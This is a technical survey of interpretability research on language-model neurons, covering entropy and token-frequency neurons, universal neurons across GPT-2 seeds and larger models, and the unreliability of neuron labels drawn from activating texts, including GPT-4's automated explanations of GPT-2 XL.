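If an ablation normally changes the loss by 0.010 but changes it by only 0.002 with the denominator held fixed, the share is 80%. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. Across the whole layer, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the highest shares. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because $\rho$ is calculated from the weights alone and still predicts the result of a causal test.

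### The same mechanism in other models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated these measurements on GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models (410 million and 1 billion parameters), Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Every model had some last-layer neurons that write mainly to the near-null directions and act partly through the normalisation. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating such neurons changed the entropy but seldom changed the model's top prediction. The explanation of how these neurons affect the output therefore applies to several model families, though the directions and strengths differ in each.

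The normalisation accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

Part of the missing effect may come from the near-null directions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu replaced the final residual stream's component in the lowest 5% of singular directions with its average, and compared this with random changes of the same length. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes but altered the predicted probabilities several times more. The normalisation's denominator stayed fixed, so this effect was direct.

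The two results are compatible because a singular value gives every token equal weight. After "She poured the milk into the", only a few tokens such as "cup" and "glass" are plausible, and a tiny change in the difference between their logits can change which ranks first. Xu found that the model's top two candidates differ unusually strongly along the smallest singular directions. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu didn't test entropy neurons, and the 5% band is wider than the 1% that Stolfo and colleagues used for most models. Still, a neuron that writes to directions with small singular values may have a direct effect on a prediction.

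Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this mechanism by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced its varying denominators with constants, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the models to recover. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Fine-tuning does not fully explain the difference, because ablation still had an effect, though a weaker one, in a model fine-tuned for equally long with its normalisation intact.

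The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, as we would expect if it had lost a mechanism for lowering confidence. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large for the entropy neurons alone to explain. Yet the loss on web text was only 0.025 higher than in the fine-tuned model with normalisation, so GPT-2 Medium can do almost as well without these neurons, at least after some retraining.

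The same experiments show that logit attribution can be unreliable when it holds the denominator fixed. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, its estimates were off by 49% of the average true direct effect, but the error was zero without layer normalisation.

In newer models, a large weight norm is no longer a reliable sign of these neurons. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) searched five models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, for last-layer neurons with a high $\rho$ and a low variance of logit effects. They found such neurons in all five, but those in Llama-3-8B had smaller norms than the model's other neurons. Neurons with small norms could still have a large effect if they activate strongly. However, the researchers didn't measure how much of the effect passes through normalisation, so for Llama-3-8B they established only that the weights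 have the expected pattern.

Post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, changes how confident the model's predictions are. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons are responsible. Base models and their post-trained versions shared most of these neurons, with very similar weight norms and logit variances, so the paper concludes that the neurons can't explain the change. But it compares only weights, and the same neurons could still activate more or less often after post-training. Its search also started from the quarter of neurons with the largest norms, so it could miss entropy neurons with small norms, like those in Llama-3-8B.

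### A small cost that prevents large errors

Lower confidence is useful when a model is likely to be wrong. Language models train on the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next, and this loss is very high for confident mistakes. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives its favourite a probability of 0.999. Halving the logits changes the loss as follows:

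| | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite is right | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| The favourite is wrong | 6.91 | 3.48 |

In this example, halving the logits lowers the average loss if the favourite is wrong more than about 0.9% of the time.

Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 Small (neuron 2378 of layer 11, the last layer). Whenever its activation exceeded its average, they reduced it to the average and recorded the change in loss on individual tokens. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented much larger losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron was active and limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, number 3228 of layer 31, had the same two effects. This is the closest the study comes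 to matching individual neurons across model families, but the researchers didn't check whether the two neurons activate on the same texts.

Entropy is only a rough stand-in for confidence, as Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge. It describes the probabilities of the next token, but a user may want to know how sure the model is of a whole answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes the calibration of a model's output, under which it classes these neurons, from how a model computes the confidence it reports in words.

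### Neurons that follow token frequency

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction toward each token's frequency in the training text. With no other information, it does best by predicting common tokens like "the" more often than rarer ones like "pear". Stolfo and colleagues studied this in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model because its training text was public, so they could count the tokens. The model's predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies when their entropy was higher.

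To find neurons that influence this, they took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average logarithm, which gave a vector $v_{freq}$ with one entry per token. For three tokens with frequencies of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the entries would be 2.3, 0 and −2.3. A neuron that adds 0.1 times this vector to the logits raises the most common token's logit by 0.23 and lowers the rarest token's logit by the same amount.

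Stolfo and colleagues then ablated each last-layer neuron twice, the second time correcting the logits so that their component along $v_{freq}$ was the same as in the normal run. For some neurons, this correction removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss, and they named these token frequency neurons. They found others in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where about 60% of the effect of the strongest examples depended on $v_{freq}$. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so the researchers estimated that model's token frequencies from a similar collection.

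Neuron 23.417 in the smaller Pythia model suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones when it activates. Surprisingly, this brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so lowering their probabilities reduces the error.

Logit attribution does detect this kind of neuron, because the neuron acts directly on the logits. But a researcher who read only the tokens it promotes most would probably see assorted rare words and might call the neuron polysemantic or meaningless. To see its role, the researcher has to compare its effect on each token's logit with that token's frequency, across the whole vocabulary.

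### What activates entropy neurons

Output weights and singular values explain what entropy neurons do once they are active, but not what activates them. Stolfo and colleagues investigated this using repeated text. When a passage repeats, a language model can predict each next token by copying. Induction heads, a type of attention head, do much of this copying. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

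The researchers took 100 passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one once. During the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When the researchers limited neuron 11.2378 to its average activation from the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Ablating two others, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised entropy, so those two had been raising its confidence.

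The effect was weaker in ordinary text. In 1,000 web texts that contained a repeated run of six tokens, limiting 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, also raises the entropy but activates strongly only at the start of a repeat. Raising the entropy there makes sense, because the second "Mr." in a text may introduce somebody new. Two entropy neurons in the same layer can therefore have the same mechanism but different triggers, in which case only the explanation of their mechanism can be reused.

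Induction heads help activate these neurons. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one such head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, which makes it nearly inactive, the average activation of neuron 11.2378 fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repeats, the activation fell only to about 8. This average output contains no information about any particular token, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that a repeat is in progress.

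That signal isn't enough by itself. Adding the same average output during the first copy, before anything had repeated, hardly activated the neurons. In most cases the induction heads' direct contribution made the entropy neurons less active. The strongest direct contributions came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in layer 11, so some of these components probably convert the signal into one that activates the neurons. Stolfo and colleagues left tracing the rest of this path to future work.

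Later studies found the connection between induction heads and entropy neurons in more realistic tasks. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions using supplied documents. In three models, ablating the five strongest induction heads made the entropy neurons less active. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons did almost nothing. Correct answers copied from a document can therefore look more uncertain than they should. To correct for this, the researchers reduced the entropy score whenever the induction heads were active. The adjusted score was somewhat better at detecting unsupported statements in summaries, but for short answers it was hardly better than average entropy in most of the six models tested.

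Tighidet and colleagues go further and claim that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and checked whether the answer came from the prompt, from what the model had learned, or from neither. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the entropy neurons turned 6.2% of the "neither" answers into copies, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But it turned only 0.5% of the answers based on learned knowledge into copies, compared with 0.9% for random neurons. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, 2.2% of the learned answers became copies and none of the "neither" answers did. At most 1% of all answers changed category in any of the five models.

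These changes also probably don't come from the confidence mechanism. The models always output the token with the highest logit, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which one is highest. Llama-3-8B adds no constant after normalising, so in that model the changed answers must come from the neurons' direct effect on the logits, which the original explanation treats as negligible.

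These studies of triggers cover only the last layer, where a neuron's output goes straight to the final normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues' anti-entropy neuron, L22.2882, is one layer earlier, so a search of the last layer would have missed it. A neuron in that earlier layer can also influence the last layer's attention heads and MLP, so the comparison of total and direct effects would need another step to separate those influences from the neuron's effect on the final denominator.

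## GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds

Gurnee and colleagues came across entropy neurons while measuring how many neurons in one GPT-2 model have a counterpart in others. They used five GPT-2 Small and five GPT-2 Medium models from Stanford. Models of the same size had the same design and training text and differed only in their random seed. That is about as little as separately trained models can differ, so the result is a rough upper limit on how many neurons would have counterparts in models that differ more.

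### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile and compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, which makes nearly 10 billion comparisons for each pair of models. Saving all the activations would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals and calculated the correlations from those. For neurons $i$ and $j$ with activations $v_i$ and $v_j$, averages $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the correlation is

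$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{\text{average of } (v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

It is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

A neuron's highest correlation can be misleading. Among 98,304 candidates, one is likely to correlate fairly well by chance. The other model may also hold the same information spread across a whole layer, so that almost any mixture of its neurons picks some of it up. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, which amounts to roughly a random rotation of the layer. If the best mixture matches neuron $i$ as well as the best real neuron does, then no single neuron in the other model is a special match for it. The excess correlation subtracts this baseline:

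$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of four other models, $\rho^m$ is the correlation with a neuron in model $m$, and $\bar\rho^{\,m}$ is the correlation with a mixture. Suppose two neurons each have best matches with an average correlation of 0.85 across the four models. If the best mixtures average 0.30 for the first neuron and 0.60 for the second, their excess correlations are 0.55 and 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so only the first qualifies.

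| Model | Neurons | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 4.16% |

They also give a count for GPT-2 Medium of 1,253 neurons, which is closer to 1.27%.

A neuron with a good match in one other model usually has one in all the others. For universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium, a neuron's best correlation in the most similar model was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tend to be at a similar depth, so a researcher looking for one could start with nearby layers.

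### What universal neurons respond to

Two statistics help to identify universal neurons. For a list of values $x$, they are

$$\text{skew} = \text{average of } \left(\tfrac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \text{average of } \left(\tfrac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

A bell curve has skew 0 and kurtosis 3. A list of 99 zeros and a single 1 has skew 9.8 and kurtosis 98, because one value lies far from the rest. If we change the 1 to −1, the skew becomes −9.8 and the kurtosis stays the same.

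Most neurons' values before the nonlinear function roughly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons' values are usually negative but occasionally very positive, which gives them high skew and kurtosis. These neurons also have large weights and a strongly negative bias, and they activate less often than other neurons in their layer. Gurnee and colleagues would expect this of a neuron that detects one specific thing. But a neuron that activates rarely, and for several unrelated things, could have the same statistics, so researchers still have to look at what activates each neuron.

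After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, they wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example by whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in the neuron's activation the label explains. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on two commas and 0 on eight other tokens, two of which are full stops. The label "comma" explains all of the variance, but "comma or full stop" explains only 37.5%. The tests and manual inspection revealed these families:

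| Family | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous-token | Whatever follows a particular kind of token, such as a comma |
| Position | Certain positions in the text, regardless of the words |
| Syntax | Grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms |
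| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Japan or medical text |

Unigram neurons were the most common and were mostly in the first two layers. Alphabet neurons are a special case of them, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one universal neuron. Within these two families, we can reuse an explanation by changing only the word or letter, but it may miss details. For example, GPT-2 has four tokens for the word "on", depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes first, and neurons for the same word can treat such variants differently.

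The existence of unigram and position neurons is somewhat surprising, because the model already receives each token and its position as input. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the unigram neurons extend the embedding by storing information about tokens that doesn't fit in the original vectors. They could find only neurons for properties they had labels for, and they expected to have missed many interpretable semantic neurons, since topics are much harder to label automatically than letters.

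### Predicting and suppressing tokens

Gurnee and colleagues then used logit attribution to study how neurons affect the output. The distribution of a neuron's effects over the vocabulary shows its role. If this distribution has high kurtosis, like the list of 99 zeros and a single 1, the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely changes most others. We call this measure vocabulary kurtosis, to distinguish it from the kurtosis of the neuron's activations.

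Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of tokens, so its effects across the vocabulary have high kurtosis and positive skew. One in GPT-2 Medium promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, so the kurtosis is also high but the skew is negative. A partition neuron affects most of the vocabulary, raising some logits and lowering others, so its effects have high variance. One such neuron promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't.

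The three roles also apply to neurons without a counterpart, because researchers can calculate the statistics from any neuron's weights. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the layers, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them near the end. The pattern was very similar across seeds. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same pattern in five Pythia models, which use separate vectors for reading and scoring tokens. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for both.

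Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended this to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The share of prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons were most common at the end. The amounts varied a lot, and both types were several times as common in the Phi models as in the other two families. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports broadly similar patterns in models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of those models, both types are mainly in the final layers, which run only once.

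Suppression neurons, surprisingly, activate far more often when the next token is one they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the neurons activate when such a token is plausible but not certain. Many prediction and suppression neurons affect the same tokens, so the model may combine several unreliable estimates into a better one, for example of whether the next token is a year.

Lad and colleagues tested this idea on words ending in "-ing". They took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL and trained simple classifiers to predict from their activations whether "ing" came next. Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. The neurons therefore carry complementary information, but the model may not combine it the way the classifiers do. If it does, an accurate explanation of one "-ing"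 neuron would cover only a small part of how the model predicts the suffix.

### Turning attention heads down

Some neurons act on attention heads in later layers. At each token position, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1. Heads often give nearly all their attention to BOS, a special token at the beginning of the text. BOS has the same vector in every text, so it carries no information about the content. It also contributes little to a head's output. For the median head in GPT-2 Medium, the vector it contributes is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

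If we treat that contribution as zero, a head that gives BOS a share $A_0$ of its attention has the output

$$o \approx (1 - A_0)\,\bar o$$

where $\bar o$ is its output if it ignored BOS and divided its attention among the other tokens in the same proportions. Raising $A_0$ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the output by 80%. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives the same factor and describes it as an implicit gate. In Gemma 7B, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examines a head that seems to do its work only when the previous token is an apostrophe. The rest of the time it attends to BOS and changes almost nothing.

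A neuron can raise $A_0$ by adding a vector to the residual stream that makes the head's query (the vector it compares with each token) a better match for BOS. Gurnee and colleagues score this with

$$h = (W_Q\,w_{out}) \cdot k_{BOS}$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces the query, $k_{BOS}$ is the vector the head compares it with for BOS, and $w_{out}$ is scaled to length 1. They call a neuron with a high positive score for some head an attention-deactivation neuron. A negative score has the opposite effect and turns the head up.

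Neuron 3594 of layer 4 had the highest score in that layer for one of the heads in layer 5. Removing the neuron's contribution from that head's input, with everything else unchanged, made the head attend less to BOS and made its output vector longer. This causal test confirms the effect predicted from the weights. The examples all come from GPT-2 Medium, so there is less evidence that this role recurs across models than there is for prediction and suppression.

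Attention-deactivation neurons change how much a head attends from later positions to the first token. The "sink neurons" in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) instead give the first token the unusually long vector associated with heads attending to it.

### Whether few counterparts mean little reuse

If only 1 to 5% of neurons have a counterpart, it seems to follow that explanations of neurons can rarely be reused. But the percentage depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled choice. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tried three thresholds on the GPT-2 Small models:

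| Minimum excess correlation | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.33% |
| 0.5 | 5.71% |
| 0.6 | 2.41% |

These models were three quarters of the way through training. Nandan and colleagues also used only 5 million tokens and compared two models at a time instead of averaging over four, which may be why their middle figure differs from the earlier 4.16%.

Correlation between single neurons also misses features that another model spreads over several neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation in one model always equals the sum of four neurons' activations in another, and those four are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Together, the four contain everything the first neuron detects, but each has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ with it. After subtracting any positive baseline, the first neuron falls below the threshold. Nandan and colleagues cite Lan and others, who used sparse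 autoencoders to separate such mixtures and found significant alignment between the features of different models.

Some neurons may lack counterparts because the models really do differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differ only in seed. Early in training, the models' probabilities became more similar and then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones never did. If two models make different predictions, we shouldn't expect all their neurons to match.

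A high correlation doesn't guarantee that an explanation carries over, either. Excess correlation compares only activations, so two matched neurons could have different effects on the output. They could also respond to different rare inputs, which would hardly change a correlation calculated over 100 million tokens.

The roles that researchers identify from the weights recur far more widely than individual neurons do, but they explain less. The description "this neuron suppresses a small set of tokens" fits many neurons in every model that Gurnee and colleagues and Lad and colleagues examined, but it doesn't specify which tokens or when the neuron activates. A researcher studying a model trained from a new seed can reuse the role and the method for detecting it, but usually has to work out the rest again.

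### Universal neurons during training

Nandan and colleagues also tracked when universal neurons appear. With the threshold at 0.5, 4.74% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters, so most of this increase came before the halfway point. Over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early-middle layers. It measures only whether a neuron still has a counterpart, not whether the neuron still responds to the same thing.

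When Nandan and colleagues set the activations of all universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially and its loss rose. Universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. They report that ablating all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions only minimally. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 Small could make nearly the same predictions without about 94% of its neurons. That would be very surprising, and someone should check the result before relying on it.

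Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran a better-controlled test on Pythia-160M. They ablated 2,672 neurons that had a counterpart in GPT-2 and, separately, the same number of other neurons from the same layers. Ablating the shared neurons hurt the model's text prediction much more. This is good evidence that shared neurons matter more than average, but larger weights may explain part of the difference, because universal neurons tend to have large weights and the control group was matched only by layer.

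### Larger models and image models

In that study, Dravid and colleagues mainly wanted to see how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They compared models of up to about 30 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. These families split text into different tokens, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron. This rule has no minimum correlation, so the counts aren't comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues. But the matches don't seem to be accidental, because scrambling the order of one model's activations left only about 20 to 100 matches.

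Larger models had more shared neurons, but a smaller share of their neurons were shared. The number of matches grew roughly as

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Pairs of Pythia models that differ only in seed show the same trend:

| Pythia model | Neurons | Matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
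| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

An exponent of 0.68 fits these pairs, so a model with ten times as many neurons has about 4.8 times as many matches, and the share of neurons with a match roughly halves.

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether GPT-2 Medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Small because it is larger. The Pythia pairs suggest that size does have this effect. But size can't fully explain the differences between models, because GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons, yet the universal share is more than three times as high in GPT-2 Small.

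Dravid and colleagues propose that a model has a limited budget for giving features their own neurons. If the features are ranked by importance, they assume that the feature of rank $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. The variable $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The model then maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{while} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

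for some constant $\kappa$. The logarithm means that isolating a feature more cleanly brings diminishing returns. In the solution, the number of features with their own neuron grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, while the less important features remain mixed together. Different models can mix them differently, which would explain why most neurons have no counterpart. An exponent of 0.68 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.5. The researchers didn't measure $\beta$ independently, so the theory shows how such a trend could arise without establishing that it is the cause.

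The theory also predicts that shared neurons become more specific as models grow. Consistent with this, their average vocabulary kurtosis rose with size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while that of the other neurons stayed low. One shared neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activation to pick out JavaScript from a separate collection of code in six programming languages. It recovered nearly all of the JavaScript, scoring 0.98 out of a possible 1. A JavaScript neuron without a counterpart scored 0.09, barely above chance. The explanation "responds to JavaScript" therefore also held for the shared neuron on new inputs, but the researchers selected this single example, so we can't tell how typical it is.

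Image models show a similar pattern. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), the earlier study that introduced this way of matching, compared eight vision models, including some that classify images, some that generate them, and some that learned from images without labels. It typically found about 50 shared concepts for each set of models and images, including faces, contours, shading and the colour red. The researchers also used a generative model to check what matched neurons respond to. One pair activated on a red hat, but generating new images that activated the pair showed that the neurons respond to red, not hats.

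Dravid and colleagues found that the number of matches between newer image classifiers and image generators also grows more slowly than the models do. DINOv3 was an exception, because its number of matches didn't rise consistently with size. Its training includes an extra constraint that keeps its internal representations similar to those from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect this changes how it organises features. If so, whether a neuron has a counterpart depends on both the training method and the data.

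### Duplicates and neurons that are almost always active

Gurnee and colleagues reported two other results that they couldn't fully explain. The first is that many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. They found 105 neurons that activate on the BOS token, for example. This seems wasteful, because one neuron with larger output weights could apparently do the same job. They considered several explanations:

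- Weight decay may encourage the model to spread a computation over several neurons.
- Dropout may have a similar effect, though in these models it acts on the MLP layer's output and not on individual neurons.
- Some duplicates may be left over from earlier in training.
- The duplicates may share a common feature but each respond to different rare ones.
- Each duplicate may make partly independent errors, so that together they are more reliable.

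Very few of these neurons have nearly identical weights, which favours the last two explanations. If the duplicates do respond to different rare features, an explanation based on their shared behaviour leaves out different features for each one.

The other puzzle is that almost all neurons that activate on most tokens have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. The cosine similarity between the two goes down to about −0.8 but hardly any lower. Such a neuron activates when the residual stream points in a certain direction, and then subtracts something close to that direction from the stream. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the layers, and few have a counterpart in other models. Gurnee and colleagues didn't know why activation frequency and the angle between the weights are so closely related.

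## Neurons labelled from the text that activates them

Gurnee and colleagues read the texts that activated many universal neurons to work out what those neurons respond to. Most labels for language-model neurons also come from activation datasets. Labelling a neuron this way doesn't require having a theory of the model's task or tracing earlier weights, so anyone can do it for any neuron. Since 2023, language models have often read the texts and written the labels. However, a label that fits all the collected texts can still be wrong.

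### One neuron with three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT puts a special token before each sentence, and the 768 numbers its last layer produces at that token can serve as a summary of the sentence. They called each of these positions a neuron. For a given neuron, they sorted sentences by its value and read the ten with the highest values.

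For neuron 221, the top sentences depended on the collection:

| Collection | Sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They begin with a date and describe a historical event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

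A researcher who had only the Quora questions would probably have concluded from the top sentences that neuron 221 detects questions about songs.

To find out how common the problem is, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth collection, a random sample of Wikipedia, and had two people judge each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or a random draw. Some sets were based on random directions, or random mixtures of the 768 numbers.

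| Source of the ten sentences | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Two people usually saw the patterns and seldom saw any in random sentences, so the patterns weren't just imagined. But they changed from one collection to the next, and each neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

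The random directions did as well as the neurons, which makes sense because these neurons are positions in BERT's residual stream and have no nonlinear function of their own. The stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, so there is little reason to expect a single position in it to mean anything. The experiment is strong evidence against labelling such positions from one collection of text, but weaker evidence about MLP neurons, because each of those does have its own nonlinear function.

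### Why the patterns appear

Suppose BERT placed every sentence on a map and the neuron measured how far east each one was. Quora questions about songs are in the far north-east, and those about maths are further west. Wikipedia passages about battles are in the far south-east, and those about villages are further west. The easternmost Quora questions are then all about songs, and the easternmost Wikipedia passages are all about battles. The neuron has the same high value for both, although songs and battles are far apart on the map and "east" means neither.

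This requires the collections to occupy different regions and similar sentences to lie close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both. A linear classifier identified which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the 768 numbers. When the annotators had found a pattern, the distances between the top sentences were also more like those between close neighbours on the map. The overlap between these two sets of distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically reliable, but the overlap is small in both cases, so clustering may not be the only cause.

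A few unusual sentences also kept appearing in the top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers left these sentences out. Differences between annotators contributed too, since one found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

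BERT does have some directions whose meaning is more stable. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, so most of the relationships between a neuron's value and the words in a sentence were specific to some of the collections. The researchers advised testing every label on several datasets.

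### GPT-4 labels 307,200 neurons

Reading the texts that most activate each neuron by hand is too slow for a whole language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a team at OpenAI instead used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. These are ordinary MLP neurons, unlike the positions in the BERT study.

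The procedure has three steps:

1. Explain. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that most activated each neuron. GPT-4 received examples from these, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short label.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 received the label and new texts without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

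Suppose GPT-4 gives two neurons the label "days of the week". With invented numbers, the predictions for one sentence might compare with the truth like this:

| Token | Predicted | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| you | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| or | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| then | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label scores 0.96 for neuron A and 0.63 for neuron B, which ignores Friday. But if the scored text had mentioned only Monday, the label would have scored a perfect 1 for neuron B. The choice of texts therefore affects both the label, through what the explainer receives, and the score, through what the simulator receives.

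OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151, a correlation that corresponds to about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activation.

In their university course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add that scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply as the explained model got larger. OpenAI suspected that the later layers of larger models were harder to explain. Scores rose slowly as the model writing the labels got larger, but GPT-4's labels were still worse than those people wrote. Asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then revising the label based on the neuron's activations on them, also raised scores.

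Part of the problem may be the neurons themselves. In layer 10, the team searched for directions that were easy to label, by repeatedly writing a label and then adjusting the direction to fit it better. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search was designed to raise this score, so the comparison favours the directions, but it shows that GPT-4 could write high-scoring labels when there was something simple to describe.

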